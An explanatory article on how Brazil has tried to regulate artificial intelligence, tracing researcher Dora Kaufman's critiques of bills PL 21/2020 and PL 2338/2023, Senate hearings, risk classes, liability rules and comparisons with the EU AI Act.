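# Dora Kaufman on regulating AI in Brazil: PL 21/2020 and PL 2338/2023

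## Dora Kaufman and the Chamber's AI bill, 2020 to 2021

Dora Kaufman, a Brazilian researcher and professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP), studies the ethical and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). She comments on AI regulation in the Brazilian press and before the Senate. Two bills (*projetos de lei*, or PLs, cited by number and year) have dominated that debate. In 2021, the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's National Congress, passed PL 21/2020, a short text of general principles. The Senate's later bill, PL 2338/2023, is longer and ties legal duties to the harm that a use of AI could cause.

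Kaufman's background is in communication studies, not law or computer science. According to *Dora Kaufman*, a profile by the Brazilian Center for International Relations (CEBRI), she has a doctorate in digital media from the University of São Paulo and completed two postdoctoral fellowships, one at the engineering institute of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. She teaches at PUC-SP in a programme on intelligence technologies and digital design. She writes a column for the business magazine *Época Negócios* and contributes to the newspapers *Valor Econômico* and *O Globo*. Her books include a 2019 book on whether AI will supplant human intelligence and *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial* ("Demystifying artificial intelligence", 2022).

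Under Brazil's 1988 Constitution, a bill must pass both houses of Congress. A deputy's bill starts in the Chamber and then goes to the Senate for review, while a senator's bill follows the reverse order. If the reviewing house approves the bill unchanged, it goes to the president to be signed or vetoed. If the reviewing house rejects the bill, it fails. If the reviewing house amends it, the bill returns to the house where it began, which can accept or reject the changes but not add new ones. Either house can also adopt a substitute text (*substitutivo*), which fully rewrites one or more pending bills. The Chamber's vote in 2021 therefore sent PL 21/2020 to the Senate but did not make it law.

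### What PL 21/2020 would have done

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck filed the bill in February 2020. Caroline Tauk, a federal judge, helped his team write it. According to the Senate transcript, she said so and defended the text at a hearing on 28 April 2022 before the commission of jurists that the Senate had appointed to redraft the AI bills. The Chamber handled the bill under its urgency procedure, which means a bill can reach the floor without waiting for the committees to finish. On 29 September 2021 the deputies passed a substitute text by 413 votes to 15.

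The resulting bill is brief, with ten articles by the count of Senator Eduardo Gomes, who later reported on the AI bills in the Senate. The text published by Câmara dos Deputados (2023) lists foundations including privacy, information security and national defence. Two others mattered a good deal to business. One is the encouragement of self-regulation, meaning codes of conduct and good-practice guides that companies set for themselves. The other is the freedom of business models, so long as they do not conflict with the law itself. The bill's principles include a beneficial purpose for humanity and non-discrimination, both of which appear in the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial* (2021). Neutrality and transparency are also among the principles.

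The bill left the detailed rules to the bodies that already oversaw each sector instead of creating an AI regulator. Those bodies were to intervene in proportion to the concrete risk of a system. Tauk gave the example of the health agencies, which could write the rules for AI in medicine. She also cited the National Council of Justice, which had already issued a resolution on the ethical use of AI in the courts in 2020.

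The text made fault the default basis for liability. A person harmed by an AI system would normally have to show that somebody involved in developing or operating it had acted wrongly. The stricter rules already in Brazilian law would still apply to consumers and to people harmed by public services. The choice of rule decides who bears the cost when nobody can say why a system went wrong. *O marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, an article from soon after the vote, put civil liability at the centre of the controversy over the bill.

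What the text lacked was any penalty. A company that ignored the principles would have faced no fine under the bill itself.

### The dispute over light rules

The case for a law of this kind is easiest to follow in the Senado Federal's *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2021), the transcript of a debate on 16 July 2021. The senators called the debate to discuss PL 872/2021, a Senate bill of the same general type, but most of the arguments also apply to the Chamber's bill.

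Sergio Paulo Gallindo, of the technology industry association Brasscom, said that the leading producers of technology let it develop, invest in it and deal with damage afterwards, rather than trying to foresee its effects and regulate them in advance. Brazil's Civil Code, he said, already made this approach possible. Igor Luna Louro, of the digital economy chamber camara-e.net, compared AI in 2021 with the internet in the 1970s. Brazil passed its internet law, the Marco Civil, only in 2014, and he asked the senators to imagine what the country would have lost by obstructing the internet at the start. He wanted a law of general guidelines, with the aviation agency regulating AI in aviation and the health agencies regulating it in medicine. Loren Spíndola, of the software association Abes, argued against the idea that a human should supervise every system, saying that nobody wants to confirm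 each message a spam filter catches.

Spíndola's point is a good argument against uniform duties, but not against strict duties for dangerous uses, and she asked for an approach based on degrees of risk. The claim about lost innovation is harder to assess. The speakers supported it with an analogy and growth forecasts, but they had no example of a general AI law that had slowed innovation, because no country they discussed had yet passed such a law.

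A year later, Tauk made a more modest version of the argument. She said AI systems differ so much between sectors that ten or fifteen articles could never regulate them, so the statute should state principles and the competent bodies should fill in the details.

Critics replied that principles without consequences do little. In a technical note on the bill, the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV, 2022), a university and think tank, devoted one part to the absence of penalties and another to the character of the proposal, which it called an "ethical frame". However, Tauk, who belonged to an FGV research group, said its technical note defended principles as the basis for sector rules. IRIS, a research institute on internet and society, objected more sharply in *Marco Legal Brasileño de Inteligencia Artificial* (2022), a submission to the commission of jurists. It found that the principles on the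 most delicate matters, non-discrimination and neutrality, had notably little legal force, and that the bill did not explain what would follow from a breach.

Some supporters of the general approach had the same worry. Fabricio da Mota Alves, who sat on the national data protection council, told the July 2021 session that broad principles were a good way to open the debate but not enough for regulation. He wanted documentation that inspectors could check and a body that could impose penalties, perhaps the national data protection authority (ANPD).

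### Kaufman's case against general principles

Kaufman started by asking whether anyone could build a principle into a system, whereas the lawyers asked what happens when a company breaks one.

Kaufman (2021), in *Inteligência Artificial e os desafios éticos*, traced the lists of AI principles then in circulation back to the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines from a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference. Governments, companies and international bodies had since produced many more. She thought them of little practical use because they were too abstract to turn into good practice for the people who develop and deploy AI. Some, such as justice and dignity, meant different things in different places, and nobody knew how to translate the principles into mathematics.

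The last of these claims depends on how the systems work. Most of the AI she had in mind uses deep learning, a statistical method. A model takes in data, such as the pixels of a scan, and returns a probability, such as the chance that a tumour is malignant. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers fit a large set of examples. A value like fairness can affect this process only if somebody expresses it as a quantity or changes the data.

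Kaufman added that a system may conform to a principle at launch but drift from it as new data come in. Only continuous monitoring would catch this, and she considered that practically unworkable in the conditions of 2021.

As evidence of bias, Kaufman cited a 2019 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that covered about 200 facial recognition algorithms and more than 18 million images. In some cases the algorithms misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. She argued that such errors can come from skewed data, but also from developers' earlier choice of which variables the model considers, or from later mistakes in labeling the examples.

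Kaufman found each of the proposed remedies inadequate. The mathematician Cédric Villani and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had suggested that outside experts audit the systems. She objected that a model its owner keeps retraining needs continuous auditing, and that trade secrecy protects most of the algorithms. She welcomed the idea of universities training engineers in ethics, but as a slow cultural change. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh wanted the person who uses the system to have a duty to explain a decision, as a doctor does. Kaufman objected that a doctor cannot explain what exceeds human understanding. She still concluded that a human being should be responsible at every stage.

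The article is about ethics in general and does not discuss PL 21/2020. Kaufman made the connection herself at the Senate session of July 2021, two months after the journal had accepted the article. Speaking first about PL 872/2021, she repeated that general principles have no universal content and that nobody had put them into mathematical terms. She asked how to incorporate a guarantee of user autonomy into a statistical model of probability. She also raised legal objections. She said that the bill provided no fines, did not specify which public body would enforce it or whether that body would be central or sectoral, and included several clauses that belonged in a national strategy rather than a statute. She was uneasy about the hurry because a hasty law could do more harm than good.

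Then a member of the public asked which was better, the Senate's bill or the Chamber's PL 21/2020. Kaufman declined to choose. She called both initiatives praiseworthy but said they had "os mesmos problemas" (the same problems): they were too general, left terms undefined and went beyond AI into digital technology as a whole. To support this, she said that the European Commission's draft of the EU's risk-based AI law, the AI Act, had 108 pages and critics already found it vague, while the Chamber's text had seven pages and the Senate's had four.

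The page count is weak evidence, because Kaufman cited the Marco Civil as an example of careful lawmaking and that law has only 32 articles. Her complaint about missing definitions and enforcement does not depend on the page count.

Her verdict was on the text of July 2021, and the deputies passed their substitute 75 days later. The substitute graded public intervention by risk, which she had called very important at the session, contrasting a film recommendation with a recommendation for a medical procedure. It still contained no fines. Her 2024 paper, *Logic and foundations of artificial intelligence and society’s reactions to maximize benefits*, gives the date and count of the vote but no opinion on the approved text.

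Kaufman may have been closer to the bill's defenders on sector rules than this suggests. Gabrielle Sarlet, a jurist on her panel at the April 2022 hearing, said she agreed with Kaufman that AI legislation had to work sector by sector or become a dead letter. However, this is Sarlet's paraphrase in the Senado Federal transcript, and it does not show that Kaufman wanted to leave all regulation to the sectors.

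### Does a legal principle have to be computable?

Pinheiro (2024) asked in *A regulação pela ética e a proposta de marco legal* whether ethics alone can regulate AI or needs a legal framework beside it. PL 21/2020 blurs that distinction because it is a proposed law made up largely of ethical principles. This matters for Kaufman's argument, which she first made against ethical guidelines and then applied to bills.

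If the difficulty of translating principles into mathematics were a reason not to legislate by principle, it would also count against most of the law. Courts have long applied standards such as good faith and reasonable care, which nobody has reduced to a formula. A law applies to the company that trains a model and the hospital or bank that uses it, not to the model itself. Legislators can order a company to test its system, keep records and pay for the damage without writing any mathematics. A Brazilian statute needs an idea of dignity that Brazilian courts can apply, not a universal one, and the Constitution already names human dignity among the foundations of the republic.

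Part of it still holds, though, because a company that has to obey a principle must eventually decide what to measure. For example, a lender might have to avoid discriminating between two groups of 100 applicants, where 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second would default. If its system flags 80% of the people in each group who would default and 20% of those who would repay, its error rates are equal across the groups. But it flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 40 would default, and 32 in the second, of whom 16 would. A flag is therefore correct 80% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. When default rates differ like this, no imperfect system of this kind can equalise both the error rates and the reliability of a flag. Either measure could reasonably be used to define non-discrimination, so a statute that only names the principle leaves the choice to the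 company, at least until a regulator or a court makes it.

The facial recognition test that Kaufman cites shows that people can measure bias once they have decided what to count, so the mathematics was not the main obstacle. PL 21/2020 gave no one both a clear duty to make that decision and the power to punish companies that ignored it. Sector regulators might have made the decision, as Tauk hoped, but the bill gave them no new penalties to enforce it. Kaufman's legal complaints in July 2021 were about this gap, and they are the stronger half of her case.

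Opacity is the harder problem. If nobody can explain a model's output, nobody can fulfil a duty to explain it. The law can instead make companies pay for harm regardless of fault, or bar such systems from certain uses. PL 21/2020 would have required victims to prove fault, except in cases involving consumers or public services. They would have had to find that fault in a process that, by Kaufman's account, exceeds human understanding. She did not draw this conclusion about the bill, but it follows from what she wrote.

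Her position had become more accommodating by the 2024 paper, which she submitted in October 2023. She wrote that general principles had raised public awareness, though they were hard to apply in practice and still did not translate into mathematical language. She argued that effective protection should combine them with global guidelines, self-regulation and law. She trusted self-regulation least, because commercial interests tend to win when they conflict with those of society. She was writing about technology companies in general and did not mention the clause in PL 21/2020 that encourages codes of conduct. Her remark is still a serious criticism when applied to that clause, because the bill contained no sanctions of its own to enforce the codes.

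## The commission of jurists and the risk-based bill, 2022 to 2023

The Senate never held a separate vote on PL 21/2020. On 3 February 2022 it grouped the Chamber's bill with two similar Senate bills, PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021, so that senators would examine all three together. Two weeks later, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco appointed a commission of 18 jurists to draft a substitute text for them. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur.

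The commission first met on 30 March 2022 and held twelve panels over four days in April and May. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) records that the commission heard more than 70 experts and received 102 written submissions, and that Senate staff studied AI rules in more than 30 OECD countries. The members approved their report on 1 December, according to minutes from Senado Federal (2022), and delivered it on 6 December. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only on 30 November, so the draft has very little on general-purpose systems.

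On 3 May 2023 Pacheco filed the draft as a new bill, PL 2338/2023. If the Senate had amended PL 21/2020, the Chamber would have made the final decision and could have kept its own short version. Because the new bill began in the Senate, the Senate would decide on any amendments the Chamber made. The Senate did not shelve the three older bills until it passed the new one in December 2024, as Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) records.

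### What Kaufman told the commission

Kaufman testified on the first day of hearings, 28 April 2022. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), she said that she had regretted from the start that all 18 members of the commission were jurists, and that she had told Mendes so several times. She said that AI was an interdisciplinary subject, but that she understood the Senate's rules allowed only jurists. Caroline Tauk, the judge who had helped to write PL 21/2020, made the same complaint more bluntly, saying that almost all the members were lawyers, most of them linked to data protection, and that a technical expert at a hearing had less influence than a member. Miriam Wimmer, a member of the commission, replied that the hearings were partly meant to make up for this.

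Kaufman also worried that the commission had too little time. It had 120 days, while she said Senate commissions usually had 180. She asked the Senate not to repeat the Chamber's urgency procedure and to publish the draft so that others could criticise it. Pacheco later extended the deadline, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta 11ª Reunião* (2022), and the members took about eight months.

She brought eight suggestions. Four of them had wide support: grade the rules by risk, cover both public and private users, give injured people a way to appeal, and keep the law flexible and compatible with international practice. The other four were more specific:

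- The law should distinguish the developer of a system from the firm that supplies it, and the organisation that uses it from the end user.
- Legislators should rethink liability for AI. As a reference she offered a European Parliament resolution of October 2020, which recommended strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest.
- Audits should concentrate on what auditors can actually examine, namely the variables that developers choose and the data they use.
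- Sector regulators should supervise AI. A single agency made her uncomfortable, because it would have to understand both AI and every field that used it.

The last suggestion confirms what Gabrielle Sarlet attributed to her at the same hearing. Kaufman wanted a general law to set guidelines and each sector agency to develop and apply them.

Kaufman is not among the speakers listed for 29 April in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) or for 13 May in its *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

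### Sorting systems by risk

PL 2338/2023 as filed has 45 articles and places most of its duties on two parties, the supplier and the operator. The supplier develops an AI system, or commissions one, to market it or use it in a service under its own name. The operator uses the system in its own activity. Kaufman had described a third kind of firm as typical of Brazil, a startup that adapts a system somebody else developed and sells it to a school, clinic or bank. The bill has no separate category for these firms, so a regulator or court would have to decide whether adapting a system counts as developing it.

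Under PL 2338/2023, the supplier of any AI system, such as a model that scores loan applicants for banks, must carry out a preliminary assessment and assign the system a risk class before putting it on the market. For a general-purpose system, the assessment must include the uses the supplier indicates. If the supplier concludes that the system is not high-risk, it keeps a record of the assessment as evidence. The supervisory authority can reclassify the system later, and the supplier faces penalties if its assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

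Suppliers grade the risk of their own products and save money by grading it low, which is the bill's obvious weakness. They must send their assessments to the authority only when the result is high risk, so the authority might learn of a wrong low grade only after a complaint, an incident or an inspection. Public bodies have less opportunity to understate risk because they must publish the preliminary assessments of all their systems.

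The top class, excessive risk, covers three banned uses of AI. Nobody may use subliminal techniques that lead people to harm their health or safety, or exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people to the same end. Public authorities may not give people a universal score, based on their social behaviour or personality, that illegitimately or disproportionately decides their access to goods, services and policies.

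The bill puts continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as live facial recognition by the police, under the same heading but does not ban it entirely. Police could use it only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it in an individual criminal case. The case would have to involve a crime with a maximum prison sentence above two years, a search for victims or missing people, or a crime in progress. An official would have to review each match before acting on it. These are real safeguards, but the two-year threshold is low enough to include simple theft, which carries up to four years under Brazil's Penal Code.

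Below the banned uses, the bill lists 14 high-risk purposes. They include credit scoring, which covers the loan model, as well as hiring and managing workers, admission to schools, access to essential services, emergency dispatch, the administration of justice, health care, criminal investigation and border control. The bill defines some of these purposes more narrowly than others. At the hearing of 29 April, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo of P&D Brasil, an association of technology manufacturers, pointed out that a driverless vehicle sowing seed on a farm is far less dangerous than one on a city street. The bill accounts for this difference by covering autonomous vehicles only where they could physically endanger people. It has no such limit for health care, so a tool that only schedules appointments could be classed as high-risk along with one that helps to diagnose cancer.

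The authority can add uses to both the high-risk and the excessive-risk lists. It must first consult the relevant sector regulator, hold a public consultation and hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact. The bill gives nine criteria, and a use has to meet only one. One criterion, that the system could negatively affect people's rights or their use of a service, covers a great many systems. The power to add uses gives the law the flexibility Kaufman wanted, but it also lets the authority prohibit a use of AI without a new vote in Congress.

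### Duties and the impact assessment

At every level of risk, suppliers and operators must be open about their use of AI, manage data to limit discriminatory bias, and protect the system's security. For high-risk systems, they must also document the decisions made in building the system, keep automatic logs, test its reliability, and take measures to make its results explainable. The people who supervise the system must be able to disregard or reverse a result and to stop the system.

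The supplier and operator of the loan model would also have to provide an algorithmic impact assessment. An independent team with technical, scientific and legal knowledge would carry it out in four stages: preparation, risk identification, mitigation and monitoring. The team would record how likely harm is, how many people it could affect, how serious it would be and what risk remains after mitigation. For systems whose effects could be irreversible, the team would have to consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. The authority would receive the assessment, and the public could read its conclusions, except for trade secrets, in a database.

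This part of the bill addresses an objection Kaufman repeated to the commission, that a system can drift out of compliance after launch. It makes the assessment a continuous process with periodic updates, and the authority decides how often they are due. The bill also covers much of what she wanted auditors to examine, since developers must document their design choices and check their data for gaps and distortions. But it does not require an outside audit in every case; the authority would decide when someone outside the supplier must carry out or audit the assessment.

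### The rights of affected people

The bank would have to tell an applicant beforehand that the process was automated and what role the system and any humans played in it. If the bank turned her down, she could ask for the main factors behind the decision, free of charge and in language she can understand. The bank would have 15 days to reply and could extend that once by another 15. She could also correct wrong data, contest the result and request human review. Brazil's data protection law already let people request a review of fully automated decisions, but did not require a human to do it.

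People have the right to contest a decision and to have a human review it when it has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on them. If human review is demonstrably impossible, the operator must find an effective alternative. A human must make the final decision when it could endanger life or have effects that are hard to reverse. The bill also bans systems that may lead to unlawful or abusive discrimination, including through criteria that look neutral, but it permits distinctions with a reasonable and legitimate justification.

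The right to an explanation has no such threshold. Read literally, it would let a viewer demand the reasons for a film recommendation.

Kaufman told the commission that nobody could fully justify a deep learning system's result, so the system's legitimacy came largely from its social benefits. Estela Aranha, a member, objected that fundamental rights could not simply be traded against benefits, and that if a technology could not respect them, the law should not permit it. Kaufman answered that the most damaging systems had failed because of the data and the developers' choice of variables, not because they were opaque. She added that the alternative to an automated decision is a human one, which is also biased.

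Auditing the data may prevent more harm than explaining individual results, but it does not help an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her. The bill mostly follows Aranha's position, though it requires only the main factors and logic of a decision, not a full account of the model's calculations.

### Who pays for harm

PL 21/2020 would normally have required the victim to prove fault. Under PL 2338/2023, suppliers and operators of high-risk or excessive-risk systems are strictly liable, whether or not they were at fault. For other systems, the bill presumes fault, and the supplier or operator must disprove it. A supplier or operator escapes liability if it proves that it did not market, use or profit from the system, or that the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable outside event was the sole cause of the harm.

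The European resolution that Kaufman had cited makes the same division. Camargo also cited the resolution and supported its approach. On 13 May the civil law professor Anderson Schreiber told the commission that strict liability is already the preferred rule in Brazilian law for unusually risky activities, and that a single rule for all AI made as little sense as a single rule for all of medicine. His colleague Caitlin Mulholland favoured strict liability as the general rule. The bill goes less far than Mulholland wanted, but much further than the Chamber's text.

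In high-risk cases, each company is liable to the extent of its participation in the harm, so a victim who no longer has to prove fault might still have to show what each company contributed. Kaufman had warned that the most complex models often involve several teams working with several datasets, which makes the origin of a failure hard to trace. Consumers are better placed because the consumer code still applies to them.

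### The authority, the fines and the sandbox

The bill leaves it to the executive branch to designate a central authority, which would apply the law, issue general rules, impose penalties and coordinate with the sector regulators through a permanent forum. This differs from Kaufman's preference because, although the sector agencies keep their powers, a central body has authority over them on AI.

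A private company can be fined up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year, capped at R$50 million per infraction. The cap takes effect at revenue of R$2.5 billion, and for a group with revenue of R$50 billion it amounts to 0.1%. For the largest companies, the more serious threat is the authority's power to suspend a system or prohibit the use of a database.

The bill gives self-regulation a smaller role. Companies may write codes of good practice, and the authority considers adherence to these codes when it sets a penalty. The authority may also approve a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies test new products. Applicants need an innovative project and a plan for winding it down, and they remain liable for harm to others. The bill does not specify which duties the authority could relax inside the sandbox, so its value to a small company would depend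 on later rules.

### What came from the European proposal

The commission's most developed foreign model was the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, the first version of the EU AI Act. At the April hearing, Fabro Steibel, of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, recommended the proposal's graded structure but said that Brazil would have to adapt its content thoroughly. Facial recognition in policing, for instance, he said, raised different questions in a country where racism was more deeply structural.

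| | European proposal, 2021 | PL 2338/2023 as filed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Banned, high-risk, limited transparency duties, all others | Excessive, high, all others |
| Initial grading | Lists in the law | Similar lists, plus a recorded assessment of every system |
| Bans | Harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, public social scoring; limits on live biometric identification by police | The same four subjects, with different conditions |
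| High-risk duties | Data quality, documentation, logs, testing, human oversight | Similar duties, plus an impact assessment with public conclusions |
| Individual rights | Notice of some AI uses; no right to an explanation or to contest | Information, explanation, contest, human review, non-discrimination |
| Civil liability | None | Strict for high and excessive risk, presumed fault for the rest |
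| Maximum fine | €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2% of revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million |

The bill's risk classes, its bans and most of its duties for high-risk systems have close European counterparts. Its main additions are the rights and the liability rules, which are also the parts closest to the jurists' expertise.

The 2021 European proposal let a company that followed an officially recognised technical standard presume that it met the corresponding legal duty. PL 2338/2023 did not adopt this system. It requires "appropriate" reliability for each sector and type of use, but leaves the procedures for certification and impact assessments to the authority. Two experts at the April hearing had stressed the importance of spelling out legal duties in technical terms. Edson Prestes, a computer scientist, compared a technical standard to a seal of guarantee.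 Luca Belli, who spoke about China's approach, said that a developer with 50,000 variables in an algorithm could not comply with a bare duty to explain it, and that the law would be useless unless somebody translated the duty into specific instructions.

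## Kaufman's objections to the 2023 bill

In 2023 Kaufman and A. Coelho argued in the newspaper *Valor Econômico* that PL 2338/2023 was a starting point but not ready to become Brazil's legal framework for AI. Their article was titled "Regular a IA, mas sem precipitação" ("Regulate AI, but without haste"). Kaufman repeated this view in *Logic and foundations of artificial intelligence and society’s reactions to maximize benefits*, the paper she submitted on 26 October 2023, and again on 31 October before the CTIA, the temporary Senate committee that examined the bill from 2023 to 2024.

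She told the senators at that hearing that she had analysed the bill in detail in *Valor* on 11 August, presumably in the same article, and had nothing to add on its content (hearing transcript, Senado Federal, *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). Her paper cites the article for one of its main reasons, which is that understanding AI supply chains and dividing responsibility along them takes time and training, and that regulators need this training too.

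Despite her objections, Kaufman told the senators that she absolutely favoured having a law and that PL 2338/2023 was without doubt the best AI bill in Congress. She thought the others were "inócuos" (ineffectual), both at protecting society and at encouraging innovation. In 2021 she had declined to choose between the pending bills, which included PL 21/2020.

### Risks that change after launch

Kaufman's paper starts from the point that the degree of risk varies by field. The bill as filed already reflects this, since it classifies systems mostly by their purpose. She adds that risk can also change during a system's life, since a modification may turn a low-risk system into a high-risk one, or the reverse.

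The bill deals with only part of this problem. The authority can reclassify a system, and suppliers of high-risk systems must keep their impact assessments up to date. But a shop could launch a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, and a year later the chatbot could start deciding who may pay in instalments. If the supplier assessed it only once, before launch, and rated it low-risk, the authority would have to notice the change itself, because the bill sets no date for reassessment. An amendment requiring a new assessment after any major change would have closed this gap.

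### Duties along the supply chain

Kaufman's criticisms about supply chains concerned the European Commission's draft law of April 2021, which she described as a reference for Brazil. In a footnote to her 2024 paper, she credits them to Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, from a United Nations panel in Geneva on 5 July 2023 in which she also took part. She wrote that the draft did not properly define the supply chain, which usually has several suppliers and implementers, or make clear whether they share the duties or one main company carries them. She argued that companies that develop language models should not have the same obligations as those that apply them. She also found it unclear whether the same rules covered open-source systems, which anyone may download and adapt.

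On 14 June 2023, before Kaufman submitted the paper, the European Parliament voted for separate duties for the developers of large general models. She told the senators that the vote had made the European proposal much more complex and that she doubted the new version could work. These two complaints are in tension, because a law that gives each company in the chain its own duties has to be more complicated than one that does not.

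The Brazilian bill had the same weakness as the European draft, since it recognised only suppliers and operators. Even some of its supporters criticised this. In a technical note for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) of the policy institute LAPIN proposed three roles: the developer, who selects the data and trains the model; the supplier, who makes the system available to others; and the deployer, who runs it for a particular purpose. One organisation could have more than one role. For example, a city health department that builds its own system to process data on dengue patients would be both developer and deployer.

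### A worked case: the refused loan

The following case is hypothetical and is not Kaufman's. A bank scores loan applicants with a tool bought from a software firm. The tool sends each applicant's bank statements to a third company's language model. The model sorts the applicant's income and spending into categories, and a simple formula estimates the chance of default from these categories. The bank refuses anyone above 10%, including one applicant who scores 12%.

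Under the filed bill, the software firm is a supplier because it developed the tool to sell it. The bank is the operator, and would also be a supplier if it had commissioned the tool for a service under its own name.

The third company's position is less clear, because the bill defines an AI system by its "predictions, recommendations or decisions", whereas the European draft also included "content". A language model works by predicting the next piece of text, so a court could decide that it fits the Brazilian definition. The company would then be the supplier of a separate system and would grade the system's risk according to the uses the company indicates. If it offers the model for writing and summarising, it could grade the risk as low.

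The software firm would not have that option, because credit scoring is on the high-risk list. It would have to manage data to counter bias and document how it built the tool, although it has never seen the data used to train the language model. The bill does not require the model's developer to provide that information, so Kaufman's objection also holds against the Brazilian text on this point.

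The bill gives the applicant a right to an explanation of the refusal but doesn't clearly assign the duty to one company. The duty most naturally falls on the bank, which made the decision, and existing law supports this reading. *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* (Machado, Anjos and colleagues, 2023), the data protection authority's assessment of the bill, compares the new right with a duty that the data protection law already places on the controller (whoever decides how to use the personal data), which here is the bank.

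The applicant's right to information before the decision is less certain. Azevedo and colleagues warned that the bill's wording could limit this right to people who hire or use a system themselves. They gave the example of a bank's credit check, which the right might not cover.

In her paper, Kaufman repeats her view that deep neural networks exceed human understanding and adds that research on explainable AI had not yet produced effective results. Taken literally, this would mean that the bank cannot comply, though that depends on how the software firm built the tool.

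In this case the last step is a formula that people can read. It might start every applicant at 5%, then add five points for irregular income and two for overdrafts. The bank can tell the applicant that irregular income was the main factor. Nobody can trace exactly why the language model labelled her income irregular, but she can show that she teaches at two schools that pay on different dates. An employee corrects the label, the score falls to 7%, and she gets the loan. She has successfully contested the decision even though the network is still opaque.

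If the language model produced the score directly, the explanation would be weaker. The software firm could delete the overdrafts from her statements, run the model again and find that the score fell from 12% to 9%. The bank would know that the overdrafts mattered, but not why the model gave them so much weight or whether some other change would have the same effect. The bill calls for the criteria and the main factors, and this kind of test supplies at least some of them.

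Azevedo and colleagues went further and argued that opacity is often a convenient excuse for keeping trade secrets. They said an auditor can judge whether a system is lawful without knowing exactly how it reached a result, for instance by checking whether the training data include enough Black people. Such audits can find discrimination across thousands of applicants, but they do not explain why the bank refused a particular applicant. Kaufman is right about that limit. Legislators could respond by requiring readable models for such decisions, and her paper does say that society should decide whether using AI in high-risk applications is justified at all.

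Her point about changing risk applies here too. If the third company updates its language model, the same bank statements may produce different labels, even if the bank and the software firm have changed nothing.

Brazilian bank customers already had a similar problem. Pesquisa FAPESP (2023) reported on disputes in which banks relied on facial recognition instead of a signature, and customers said they had signed no document and did not know they were taking out a service. The São Paulo state court usually sided with the banks because it considered the method secure. Godoy, a researcher whose group studied these systems, disagreed. She said customers had difficulty contesting the banks because nobody knew which company provided the service or what criteria it used. The filed bill would have entitled customers to a general description of the system and the name of its operator, which in these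 cases was the bank they already knew. The list of required information did not include the supplier's name.

### What the final EU AI Act added

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. These rules have applied since August 2025. The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations.

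Developers of the most powerful models have further duties, including testing, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of open-source models below that level do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but must still follow the copyright and training summary rules.

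This meets Kaufman's objections about language models and open source fairly directly. In the loan case, the third company would have to inform the software firm, which would have the main duties for the scoring tool. The bank would have to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision to the applicant. The Act also covers the shop's chatbot, because a company takes on the supplier's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. But the Act does not make neural networks easier to understand, and if the software firm used an exempt open-source model, it would have to rely on whatever the developer chose to publish.

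### Standards, inspectors and company promises

Kaufman writes in her paper that experts agree any AI regulation needs standards to be effective. At the hearing, she added that regulators would need indicators to measure and tools for inspection, and asked who would inspect a technology with little or no transparency, and how.

To check the loan tool for bias, for example, an inspector would have to know which groups to compare, which data to use and how large a difference is too large. The bill left such questions to the future authority and to companies' own codes. Kaufman mentioned some work that might help, including capAI, a checking procedure from the universities of Oxford and Bologna, and standards from the engineering association IEEE.

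Standards need not come before the law, because experts can write better standards once they know which legal duties the standards are supposed to serve. The EU passed its law first, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. Kaufman's worry was therefore realistic, but the proposal also shows that legislators can delay particular duties without restarting the whole law.

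Kaufman did not expect companies to fill the gap themselves. Her paper cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who recalled many meetings in Brussels where politicians and officials had favoured industry codes without outside control, an approach that proved ineffective. Her most recent example of self-regulation was the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had founded in July 2023. It was then only three months old, too new to show whether she was right.

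Machado and colleagues called the bill's mix of company codes and public supervision "regulated self-regulation" and did not object to it. Azevedo and colleagues wanted the authority, when setting a penalty, to give a company credit for its code only if the company proved it had tried to put the code into practice. Their amendment would have partly met Kaufman's objection.

Kaufman's broadest claim is that regulation is necessary but not sufficient. She told the senators that any regulation had to come with infrastructure, research funding and technical norms. The same is true of most laws, so her claim gives little reason to delay this one and is a better argument for spending money alongside it.

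### The hearing of 31 October 2023

The committee had called the hearing to discuss elections, disinformation and journalism. Kaufman, the eighth of nine speakers, said that others had already covered some of these subjects, and she used her ten minutes to talk about how Brazil should write the law.

Kaufman said that no Western region had an AI framework in force, which she attributed to the difficulty of the subject. The European process had begun in 2018, and Brazil's internet law had taken five years of debate. PL 2338/2023 was six months old and did not cover generative AI. She feared the law would be either so complex that it favoured large companies, which can always find ways to comply, or so general that it protected nobody.

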